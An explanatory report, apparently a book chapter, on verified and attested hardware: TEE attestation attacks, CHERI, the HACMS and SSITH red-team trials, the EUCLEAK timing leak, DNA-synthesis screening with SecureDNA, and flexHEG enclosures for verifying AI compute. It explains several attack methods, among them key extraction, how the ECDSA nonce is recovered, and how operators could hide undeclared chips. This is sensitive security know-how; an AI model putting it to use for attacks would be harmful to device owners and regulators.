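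- TEE.fail extended the threat to newer servers with DDR5 memory, including ones using Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and showed that it also undermined the evidence for attached Nvidia GPUs.

TEEs are meant to stop whoever has the machine from reading or changing their contents, and that guarantee failed. Losing an attestation key is worse than exposing one customer's data, because whoever has the key can sign a perfect report for software running on an unprotected computer. A Verifier can't detect this until the maker revokes the key.

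Intel and AMD answered that such physical attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is meant to resist. They advised customers to rely on the physical security of data centres. This is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its cloud company's guards but worries about hackers and the company's other customers.

AMD's August bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), disclosed another attack that needs physical access. The attack could let someone run code on the security processor, which holds the encryption keys. It is unclear from the bulletin whether the attack involves the memory connection. AMD again called the attack outside its threat model, but this time it supplied firmware fixes as an extra layer of defence. AMD also lists protections against physical and side-channel attacks among the new features of the EPYC 9006, but the list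 doesn't show whether they would stop the 2025 attacks.

### When the operator is the party being checked

In compute governance, the Verifier may be a regulator or a foreign government, and the Prover may be the company that owns the data centre. The company under suspicion then employs the guards, can open any server and work on it for months, and may have far more money than a university laboratory. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attacker from their threat models.

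An operator may not need to open the machine to attack it. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker with high privileges enable a debug interface and perhaps read or change protected data. A hacker would have to gain those privileges first, but the operator of the server may already have them. AMD has released a fix, but it helps a Verifier only if the Verifier rejects machines that lack it.

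Attestation still makes cheating harder. Each chip has its own key, so an operator who wants to fake reports from 1,000 servers may have to extract 1,000 keys. If one technician could do one server a day, 20 technicians would need 50 days. That much work might deter a company whose employees could report it, but probably not a state running a secret military project. A flaw that could be exploited remotely would remove this obstacle.

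Physical safeguards can provide some of the missing evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the standard for treaties should be hardware that reveals tampering, since no hardware can resist every attack. The model is nuclear inspection, in which a broken seal prompts questions even if nobody knows what happened behind it. An inspector who finds every seal intact has more reason to believe the attestation reports. Proposals such as flexHEG would add a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip for the same reason.

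Seals and reports cover only the machines that the Verifier knows about. An operator could submit accurate reports from 10,000 registered chips while training a forbidden model on chips it never declared. To catch this, the Verifier needs a reliable count of all the operator's chips as well as a signature from each one.

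## What has verified hardware done for cybersecurity so far?

Few computers in everyday use contain verified hardware, so most evidence of how well it protects them comes from prototypes and organised attacks. In the best-known trial, a helicopter withstood professional hackers, but its defences were verified software running on an ordinary processor. CHERI, the technology behind Morello and CHERIoT-Ibex, is one of the most developed attempts to build protection into the processor itself.

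### How CHERI stops an overflow

Programs find data in memory with pointers, which on most computers are just numeric addresses. A program written in C or C++ can easily use a pointer to reach past the data the pointer was meant for. These memory-safety errors account for around 70% of security flaws, according to Electronics World's *Preventing cyberattacks with next-gen CHERI technologies*, a sponsored article about CHERI products.

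Suppose a program stores a user's name in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, that occupies the 16 bytes at addresses 1000 to 1015. Address 1016 holds a byte that is 1 if the user is an administrator and 0 otherwise. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so an attacker can type 16 letters followed by a byte with the value 1. An ordinary processor writes the 17th byte to address 1016, and the attacker becomes an administrator.

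A CHERI processor blocks this attack by replacing the pointer with a capability, which contains the address, the limits of the memory that the program may reach through it, and permissions such as reading and writing. On 64-bit processors, a capability takes up 128 bits plus a one-bit tag, according to Light Blue Touchpaper.

1. When the program reserves the buffer, it receives a capability for addresses 1000 to 1015 with permission to read and write.
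2. Each time the program writes a byte, the processor checks that the tag is 1, that the capability permits writing and that the address is within the limits.
3. The first 16 writes pass. The 17th is outside the limits, so the processor refuses it and interrupts the program.

If the attacker tries to forge a capability with wider limits by writing ordinary data over an existing one, the processor sets the tag to 0, and ordinary programs can't set it back to 1. They can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them, a property the Morello proof established for the instruction set.

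When CHERI blocks an invalid memory access, the program may still crash, so an attacker could use the bug to shut down a service. CHERI also can't prevent errors that involve only permitted memory accesses, such as a program accepting the wrong password.

### What CHERI blocks and what it costs

Microsoft's security engineers studied the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019 and estimated that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have blocked at least two-thirds of them. If memory errors cause 70% of all flaws, that is about 47% of all flaws. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, promises "up to 70% fewer vulnerabilities" in its advertisement *Stay at the Edge*. Reaching 70% would require CHERI to block every memory-safety flaw. Microsoft's lower figure is still only an estimate. *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) says that Microsoft had reviewed CHERI on simulated hardware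 and planned to study it more deeply on Morello, the first fast processor to include it.

The checks take little time, but capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers. For example, a list item that holds an 8-byte number and an 8-byte pointer to the next item normally takes up 16 bytes. With CHERI, the pointer grows to 16 bytes and has to start at an address divisible by 16, so the item takes up 32 bytes. Half as many items fit in the processor's cache, so the program has to wait for main memory more often. A program that mostly handles plain numbers, such as an image filter, would slow down much less.

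Existing programs usually need few changes to run on CHERI. In a study mentioned on Light Blue Touchpaper, engineers adapted 6 million lines of C and C++ by changing about 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. Programmers still have to recompile and test everything, and code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers takes more work.

CHERI is only now reaching commercial chips. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* announced the first silicon with CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for small devices. The chip, ICENI, comes from SCI Semiconductor, which the announcement's author co-founded. ICENI uses the CHERIoT-Ibex core, runs at up to 250 MHz and also stops programs from using memory after releasing it. According to Finney's *The leading Root-of-Trust now integrates CHERI security technology*, the planned Earl Grey 2 will also use a CHERIoT version of Ibex.

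For larger computers, there is so far mainly a design. lowRISC's *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026) describes a 64-bit system that can run Linux. lowRISC published the design with the British government's backing. Chip companies can evaluate it and use it as a starting point, but someone still has to turn it into a product.

### Hacking a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether formal methods could protect real vehicles. Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter. Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a Red Team of professional hackers attacked both vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. The hackers had the source code and documentation, and took part in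 design meetings.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team at first broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the hackers could have crashed it or flown it anywhere.

The helicopter had a flight computer, which steered, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. Boeing's engineers divided the mission computer's software into parts running on seL4, which is proven to stop one part from reading or changing another's data without permission. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own part. A command from the ground could reach the flight computer only after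 the cryptographic software had authenticated it.

The Red Team then had six weeks to break in and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. DARPA then gave the hackers full control of the part that ran the camera, and they couldn't break out of it. In February 2017 they tried again while the helicopter was flying with people aboard. They used rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick, and compromised some subsystems without endangering the flight. In its final report, the Red Team found the vehicles resilient to most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

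HACMS is strong evidence for verified software and for isolating critical programs. It is much weaker evidence for verified hardware, because the vehicles used commercial processors that no one had proved correct, and the reported attacks came through software, radio links and a USB port. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, writes in *seL4* (2026) that "all bets are off" if the hardware has bugs or an attacker can make it misbehave. The trial also suggests that owners can greatly improve security without replacing the processor, at least against attackers who can't physically reach it.

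The HACMS team excluded radio jamming and the theft of an authorised operator's identity. seL4's proofs don't cover information leaks through timing, and so far they apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which relied on the mission computer to shield it from the outside world. The researchers had proofs about individual components but no single theorem about the security of the whole aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that could still threaten drones built this way.

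seL4 has since moved beyond military research. At the 2021 DEF CON conference, DARPA invited hackers to steal a drone that ran it, and Heiser reports that none succeeded. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024.

### A bug bounty for processors

DARPA tested hardware protection more directly in its SSITH programme (System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware), which also funded some of the research on CHERI. Teams designed processors to resist seven classes of weakness, including memory errors and code injection (getting a computer to run an attacker's instructions). From July to October 2020, DARPA offered cash rewards to anyone who could defeat the processors' protections.

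DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) describes how the teams put their RISC-V designs on FPGAs (programmable chips that can imitate other chips) in Amazon's cloud. They installed programs with known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit on an ordinary processor. They also challenged the hackers to write their own vulnerable programs and use them to violate the processors' security claims.

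More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours attacking more than 980 of these emulated processors. They found ten flaws, seven critical and three high in severity. Most of the reports involved programs that the researchers had written themselves. The designers fixed three or four of the flaws during the contest (DARPA gives both figures) and left the others for later.

Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, the firmware and the operating system. A proof about only one of these layers could have missed them. Erbsen and colleagues proved a single theorem about their whole lightbulb to avoid missing flaws of this kind.

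The bounty tested the designs but not manufactured chips. The hackers worked over the internet, so they couldn't measure a chip's radiation, tamper with its packaging or attack it in the factory. They also had less time to study these processors than they would have had with a common commercial one. To work out how much risk SSITH removes, DARPA would need to compare the ten flaws with the results of an equal effort against unprotected processors.

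### How certified chips leaked keys

EUCLEAK, the leak in the YubiKey 5 Series, came from chips that had passed one of the most demanding security evaluations available. The keys sign login challenges with a standard method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip chooses a fresh secret number k and computes

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

where h is a hash of the challenge, d is the private key, r is a public number derived from k, and n is a large public prime. "Mod n" means that the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. Dividing by k means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by k.

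An outsider knows everything in this equation except k and d. If he learns k, he can rearrange it to find the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

For example, if n = 23, h = 5, r = 7 and s = 2, an attacker who learns that k = 3 calculates 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, then divides by 7 modulo 23. This gives the private key, 10, because 7 × 10 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

NinjaLab traced the leak to the step in which the chip divides by k, which took Infineon's software longer for some numbers than for others. The usual method for this step, Euclid's algorithm, divides one number by another, keeps the remainder and repeats. With n = 23, it needs two divisions if k is 2 and five if k is 14. An attacker can detect such differences by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions and use them to work out k. Real keys use far larger numbers and the analysis is much harder,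 but a few minutes of measurements are enough.

The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. If, for illustration, each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95^80, or about 1.7%. The evaluators more likely shared a blind spot or relied on one another's earlier work, so the 80 certificates provided much less evidence than 80 independent investigations would have.

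Evidence about the chip's manufacture and firmware would not have exposed EUCLEAK either. Even a proof that the software always produced correct signatures would not have revealed the vulnerability, because the signatures were correct.

Trying to prove that the running time doesn't depend on any secret would probably have exposed the flaw. Knox and Parfait don't cover electromagnetic leaks, but they would probably have rejected Infineon's software because of its uneven timing. Publishing the code would also have given outside experts a chance to notice the problem. Because the code was secret, NinjaLab had to work out how it behaved by studying a similar Infineon chip in a product that researchers could program.

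Fixes reached only some customers. In May 2024, Yubico replaced Infineon's software with its own, starting with firmware version 5.7. It can't update the firmware on keys it has already made, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, so older keys remain vulnerable. Infineon had a patch, but it had not passed a Common Criteria evaluation when NinjaLab published its findings. Customers who required certified software would have had to keep using the version with the known flaw.

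The danger to most owners is small. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the severity as moderate, because an attacker needs the key, special equipment and knowledge of the target accounts. NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected keys, which still protect them against phishing.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws in large numbers, so defenders have less time to repair them, and many are already slow to do so. *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor*, The Next Web's promotional profile of the company Dover Microsystems, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025. It also cites an IBM study in which one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". That label may include breaches in which attackers used AI only to write convincing emails, so the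 figure doesn't show how many software flaws AI found.

Suppose attackers know of 100 critical flaws in a company's software, and the company fixes 26 of them, leaving 74. If AI raises the number of known flaws to 1,000, fixing the same share would leave 740.

| Response | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|
| No change | 740 |
| Processors that block half of the flaws | 370 |
| Fixing 90% of the flaws | 100 |
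| Both | 50 |

All these numbers except the rate of repair are invented, but they show why faster patching is the better first response. It can remove more flaws than CHERI would, including flaws unrelated to memory, and it works on computers that people already own. AI can help by finding flaws before a product is released and by writing patches.

Hardware protection is more valuable where patches arrive late or never. Nobody can patch an old YubiKey, and factories and power stations often run equipment for many years without updates. CHERI also blocks memory errors that no defender knows about yet, which is useful if attackers' AI systems find them first. Such protection is therefore most valuable in new devices that will stay in use for a long time.

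AI may also find flaws in processors, and these flaws are harder to repair than software flaws. Protective circuits could contain errors too, including CoreGuard, which Dover sells to sit beside a processor and check every instruction against programmable rules. Dover's founder, Jothy Rosenberg, argues that software has bugs but that hardware "can't be manipulated in the same way", though GhostWrite is a counterexample. If AI finds hardware errors more often, manufacturers will have more reason to prove their designs correct before making the chips.

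### Why adoption is slow

In *CHERI Mocha*, Orensanz Martinez (2026) names cost as one barrier to CHERI, along with technical and business risk. He is the chief executive of lowRISC, which publishes open designs partly so that companies can share the expense. He compares the sizes of three versions of Ibex in thousands of logic gates.

| Processor | Size | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 57 | – |
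| Ibex with ordinary memory protection | 81 | 42% |
| Ibex with CHERIoT | 90 | 57% |

A CHERIoT processor needs only about 11% more gates than one with ordinary memory protection. The processor is one part of a chip, so the whole chip grows by a smaller percentage. Changing suppliers, adapting software and retesting the product may cost more than the extra gates. ICENI's makers have tried to reduce this expense by giving it the same pin layout as older microcontrollers, so that it can fit existing circuit boards.

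Old code is another barrier. Malenko (2026) estimates that there are trillions of lines of C and C++, compared with about 40 million in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Rust suits new programs, but rewriting all the existing C and C++ in it is unrealistic. CHERI can protect the old code with far fewer changes, but only after people buy new chips. Chip companies have little reason to make those chips until enough software runs on them.

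Verified software has had a similar problem. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, so a company that adopts it has to build or find them. Heiser writes that most of the successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of his university. Newer systems such as LionsOS provide many of the missing parts.

Buyers also can't easily tell how secure a chip is. They can compare microcontrollers' prices and speeds, but they can't observe the break-ins that a safer chip would prevent. Certificates aren't a reliable guide, because the chips with the EUCLEAK vulnerability were certified. If customers don't know which chips are well verified, a manufacturer that spends money on proofs may lose sales to one that doesn't.

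Governments can change these incentives. The CHERI project notes that Britain included CHERI in its industrial strategy in June 2025, and SCI Semiconductor designed ICENI with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act in mind. Such rules will help verified hardware most if regulators ask manufacturers for evidence that outsiders can check, not just another certificate.

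## What could verified hardware do for biodefence?

Biodefence, which means protecting people from natural and deliberate disease outbreaks, is the least developed of the three uses proposed for verified hardware. Attested biological sensors are still mostly an idea. Software that screens DNA orders already works, but DNA-making machines that can prove they screened every job exist mainly in proposals and a new American policy.

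### One reading from an air sensor

Suppose a railway company uses a sensor to test a station's air for a virus and sends the readings to a national health agency. The company would lose money if the station closed, so passengers have reason to doubt its figures. Buterin has this kind of distrust in mind when he includes biological sensors among the devices that should be open and verifiable.

A pump draws in air and traps its particles in a liquid. A chemical test reacts to the virus, the electronics turn the reaction into a signal, and software calculates that the air holds 40 virus particles per cubic metre. The sensor's root of trust signs this result together with the time, the device's identity, a hash of the software and a serial number that increases by one with each result. The railway's server forwards the message to the agency, which checks the signature and compares the hash with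 that of the approved software.

| What goes wrong | Does the signed, attested reading help? |
|---|---|
| The railway changes 40 to 4 on its server | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| The railway deletes the reading | Yes, because a serial number is missing |
| Someone installs software that halves every result | Yes, because the hash is wrong |
| Someone feeds clean air into the inlet | No, because the sensor correctly measures the wrong air |
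| The test chemicals have expired | Only if the device checks them |
| The agency hides the reading | Only if someone else receives a copy |

A false sample is the hardest of these problems for a chip to solve, because it enters the sensor before there is any data to sign. A sealed inlet makes it harder to introduce one. The agency can also compare the readings with those of nearby sensors run by other people, or with samples its own staff collect without warning.

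A reading with a valid signature can still be a false alarm. In 2023, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis described an air monitor that can detect the coronavirus in about five minutes. A device that took a reading every five minutes would take 288 a day. If one in 1,000 virus-free samples tested positive, the device would raise a false alarm about every three and a half days.

### Keeping sensors from watching people

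People may also worry that a health sensor will collect more than it should. Air and sewage contain human DNA, and a sensor in a public place could hide a microphone. Attestation can show that a device runs published software that reports only virus levels and deletes everything else. It can't rule out a second circuit hidden from the software. Someone would have to inspect the hardware to find one, perhaps with infrared imaging.

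Even an accurate virus count can expose people if it covers too few of them. A result from a dormitory with 50 residents might reveal an illness that one of them wanted to keep private, while a result from a sewer that serves 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The agency therefore has to decide where to sample and how much detail to publish. A laboratory could also keep a bottle of sewage and later sequence the human DNA in it, which no chip in the sensor can prevent.

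### Detection networks today

The largest networks that monitor for pathogens rely on people to carry samples to laboratories. BioWatch, which the US government started in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks, draws city air through filters that workers collect for testing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national wastewater programme, started in 2020, has gathered results from more than 1,000 sites. SecureBio, a non-profit, sequences the genetic material in wastewater to look for viruses that no existing test targets.

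None of these networks appears to use attested sensors. A laboratory instrument could sign its result, but the signature wouldn't show that the bottled sample came from the right sewer or that nobody had diluted it. Sealed containers, records of who handled each sample and repeat tests at a second laboratory would probably help these networks more than a new chip. Attested hardware will matter more if automatic sensors replace the filters and bottles.

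### How SecureDNA compares secret queries

DNA synthesis is a better fit for verified hardware because orders are already digital. A researcher sends a sequence to a supplier, or enters it into a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the researcher's own laboratory. Screening software then compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. The order and the list may both need to stay confidential, because the order may be a trade secret and a list of newly discovered threats could help someone misuse them.

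SecureDNA, a free screening system launched in late 2022, compares DNA orders with a database of hazardous sequences without revealing either. The supplier's software first cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, as Baum, Berlips and colleagues explain in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). Ordinary hashing wouldn't hide the pieces, because someone could hash known sequences and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key. A separate computer, the keyserver, holds this key, so neither the supplier nor the database has it.

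The supplier disguises each piece before sending it to the keyserver. In a simplified example with small numbers, all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the software has turned one piece of DNA into the number 3, the keyserver's secret key is 5, and the supplier randomly picks 4 as the blinding number.

1. The supplier calculates 3^4 and sends the result, 12, to the keyserver.
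2. The keyserver raises 12 to the power of its key, 5, and returns the result, 18.
3. The supplier removes the blinding by raising 18 to the power of 3, which gives 13. (This works because 4 × 3 = 12, and the powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, so raising a number to the power of 12 leaves it unchanged.)
4. The supplier sends 13 to the database, which looks for it in a table of dangerous sequences hashed with the same key.

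The final number, 13, equals 3^5, so the keyserver would have obtained it from the original piece. But the keyserver received only 12 and the database only 13. The numbers in a real system are so large that neither can recover the DNA from what it receives. The database still learns the order's length and perhaps whether it shares pieces with other orders. If there is a match, the database also learns which group of hazardous entries was involved.

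The keyserver is the most sensitive part of the system, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several keyservers. In one arrangement, any three of five keyservers can process a query together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. The keyservers also replace their shares regularly, so shares stolen at different times can't be combined to recover the key.

Baum and colleagues tested a DNA screening system on more than 67 million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. Over 99% of sequences passed. The team investigated every alert and refusal and found no random false alarms. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched. The system was a prototype, and the team included its designers.

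Outside analysts have since checked parts of the design. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) used formal methods to examine the messages the computers exchange. It found structural weaknesses in the protocols, then proposed and verified corrections.

Outsiders can read most of SecureDNA's code, but they couldn't check a secret list of hazards for missing entries. Every entry in the 2024 version was a publicly known hazard, but the design allows scientists to add a new threat without revealing it to the database or the keyservers. If they did, outsiders would have to rely on trusted testers to judge the quality of the list.

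### What a root of trust would add to a benchtop machine

SecureDNA already produces some evidence that screening took place. After each query, the database returns a signed, dated record of how many pieces it checked and which version of the list it used. Each machine also sends its own certificate with its queries. A supplier can keep the signed record to show that it followed good practice, which may protect it from liability if someone misuses its product.

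A regulator wants evidence about the DNA that the machine made, but the signature is only evidence about a query. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that software can't force a machine to take part in screening unless its hardware is locked. A root of trust could lock the hardware.

1. When the machine starts, the root of trust measures the control software and reports the result to the screening service.
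2. The approved software prepares the blinded queries and adds a nonce and a disguised fingerprint of the order.
3. The service returns a signed permission containing the same nonce and fingerprint, the date and the version of the list.
4. The root of trust checks that the permission is genuine, belongs to this order and relies on a list recent enough to satisfy the rules. Only then does it let the machine start.
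5. It signs a record of the job for a later inspection.

The nonce shows that the permission is new, and the list version shows whether the check used the current list. An inspector could verify the record without seeing the customer's sequence.

The computing hardware would be cheap, since the prototype's software ran fast enough for a benchtop machine on a $50 Raspberry Pi. Protecting the lock from tampering would cost more. A benchtop machine's owner may keep it for years in a private room, so the root of trust needs the same physical protection as in an AI server whose operator is under suspicion. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, a report from the American think tank IFP, recommends a security certification system for these machines and says that cryptographic methods can allow central screening of machines with no network connection. In principle, a researcher could carry the disguised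 query and the signed answer between the machine and a connected computer.

Unlike the DNA machine that Tegmark and Omohundro imagined, a locked synthesiser would prove only that a sequence had passed a particular check on a particular date. The check needs regular maintenance. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a 2025 study found a gap in commercial screening software, and the screening companies had released fixes by the time the study appeared.

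### Screening rules in late 2026

The first US screening guidance, published in 2010, was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it also asked makers of benchtop machines to build in regularly updated screening that others could verify. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

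The replacement was issued on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening systems that NIST has verified. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run mock attacks on the screening systems. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

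For benchtop machines, the policy goes further than the 2024 framework. The machine itself must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and limited offline use must meet conditions that NIST has verified. A root of trust could enforce this behaviour, though NTI doesn't say whether the policy requires any particular chip.

Britain and the European Union have moved more slowly towards binding rules. In guidance issued in October 2024, the British government asked suppliers to screen orders and customers but did not legally require them to. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would introduce new biosecurity safeguards, but full negotiations on it had not begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want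 access to the American market.

### Does the law matter more than the chip?

Many specialists worry more about who has to screen orders than about whether the machine's chip is secure. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the present arrangement largely an honour system. He argues that companies that skip screening avoid its costs and may win the orders that careful companies turn away. The new American policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China.

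Customer checks are another weak point, because a chip can confirm which account placed an order but not whether its owner has a good reason to want the DNA. To address this, SecureDNA lets a laboratory's biosafety officer sign a permit for the sequences the laboratory may use. The laboratory's members then confirm their identity with a security key or a one-time code. The permit is only as reliable as the officer's judgement, and Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, expects the new US policy on synthetic DNA to add greatly to biosafety officers' work, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*.

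The law should come first, as a hypothetical example illustrates. If the law requires 80% of machines to screen and 90% of those do so reliably, 72% of all machines screen reliably. Better chips that raise the 90% to 99% would bring the total to about 79%. Extending the law to every machine would bring it to 90% without new chips.

Defenders of verified hardware can reply that a legal duty needs some way to detect violations. A central supplier has staff and records that an inspector can examine, but the owner of a benchtop machine may be the only person who can report what it made. As more synthesis moves into private laboratories, a rule that machines must refuse unauthorised jobs will depend more on hardware that the machines' owners can't easily change. Signed evidence could also make wider laws easier to accept, because companies could prove compliance without showing their customers'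 designs to a regulator or a foreign government.

Evidence of screening need not be public. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 that the funder Sentinel Bio supports, including getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and keeping criminals from finding out which suppliers are weakest. Buterin's ideal of security that everyone can check would conflict with the second goal if it meant publishing every supplier's results. A regulator could instead check the signed records privately and publish only the overall rate of compliance.

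Congress is considering bills to close the legal gap. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants a single law that covers every supplier and every maker of benchtop machines selling to American or foreign customers, whoever funds the buyer.

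New laws and better chips won't quickly change the machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the November policy applies only to new synthesisers, 王 reports. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Baum and colleagues had proposed subsidising such trade-ins, which would give owners a reason to replace a working machine with one that has screening built into its hardware.

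## How could hardware check claims about AI training and use?

Hardware could check claims about AI by recording what each chip does and signing a summary that the chip's owner can't change. Attestation reports from current GPUs cover a chip's identity, firmware and settings, but not the work it does.

### The claims and the chips

An AI company might claim that it trained a model with less than a set amount of computing, that the model on its servers is the one that passed a safety test, or that a cluster of chips is used only to answer users' questions, not for training. Some laws already depend on such claims. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical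 way to check the figures companies report.

A company could prove its claims by showing an inspector all its code and records, but these contain its most valuable secrets. The proposed hardware is meant to let the company prove one fact while keeping the rest private.

Chips are a convenient place to check because training a leading model takes thousands of them. They fill a building and use a lot of power, so they are harder to hide than a model or dataset, which anyone can copy onto a disk. Few factories can make them. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. A government with influence over those plants could require a checking mechanism in every new AI chip. It would lose this option if advanced chipmaking spread, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

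### FlexHEG and its three properties

The most detailed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler computer called the guarantee processor.

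Davidad's talk *flexHEG* starts from three standard properties in information security: confidentiality (nobody else can read your data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation). Davidad wants the owner of a chip to be able to rely on the hardware for confidentiality and integrity, whatever updates the chip later receives. A governing authority would control availability. It could block forbidden computations even if a foreign government were secretly helping the owner, but only under rules the owner could see.

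He adds that authorities must be able to update the rules quickly and that the whole system must work without sending any data out of the building. An owner could then keep a dangerous AI system completely cut off from the internet and still obey the rules.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's work, checks it against the rules and signs the results. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend connecting it through an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then inspect this traffic without relying on the AI chip to report it. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which lets the guarantee processor determine exactly which chips are working together.

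The best place for an interlock depends on how much traffic it can handle. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power. They favour the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because other companies can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. An interlock there would cover less of the chip's work, because much of the data never leaves the server.

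Traffic alone doesn't show what the AI chip calculates, so the developer would declare each step, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, and the guarantee processor would redo a random sample. If 1% of the steps were false, a few hundred checks would probably catch at least one, as with sampling chips for inspection.

Redoing calculations takes a fairly powerful processor. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, although they say less could work. Divided equally, Blackwell's 208 billion transistors come to about 1.1 billion per unit, roughly 10,000 times as many as in a small core like Ibex. A guarantee processor that powerful would be far harder to prove correct than Ibex. Designers could keep the keys and rules on a small verified core and do the recalculations on a larger unit, but a fault in the larger unit could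 still let false claims through.

### The sealed enclosure

The enclosure protects the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor from physical tampering. In one design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and sensors detect the change in the mesh's electrical resistance if someone cuts or drills it. The enclosure then erases its secrets, including the key used to sign claims. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

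Erasing the keys is enough if the hardware only has to support claims about past work, because the Verifier will notice that the signatures have stopped. But if the hardware has to enforce a rule, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently, for example with a voltage surge. Otherwise, the owner could break the enclosure open and use the bare chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

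AI chips are difficult to seal because they get hot and sometimes break. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the enclosure. Sealing a whole rack is simpler, but someone may then have to open it when one chip breaks. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a rack of 72 would have about a 97.5% chance of at least one failure. Designers could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

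Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a security standard, and nobody has publicly broken them. But Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate what this would cost per device. Tamper-proofing is therefore still an untested goal for flexHEG.

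### Signed rule updates

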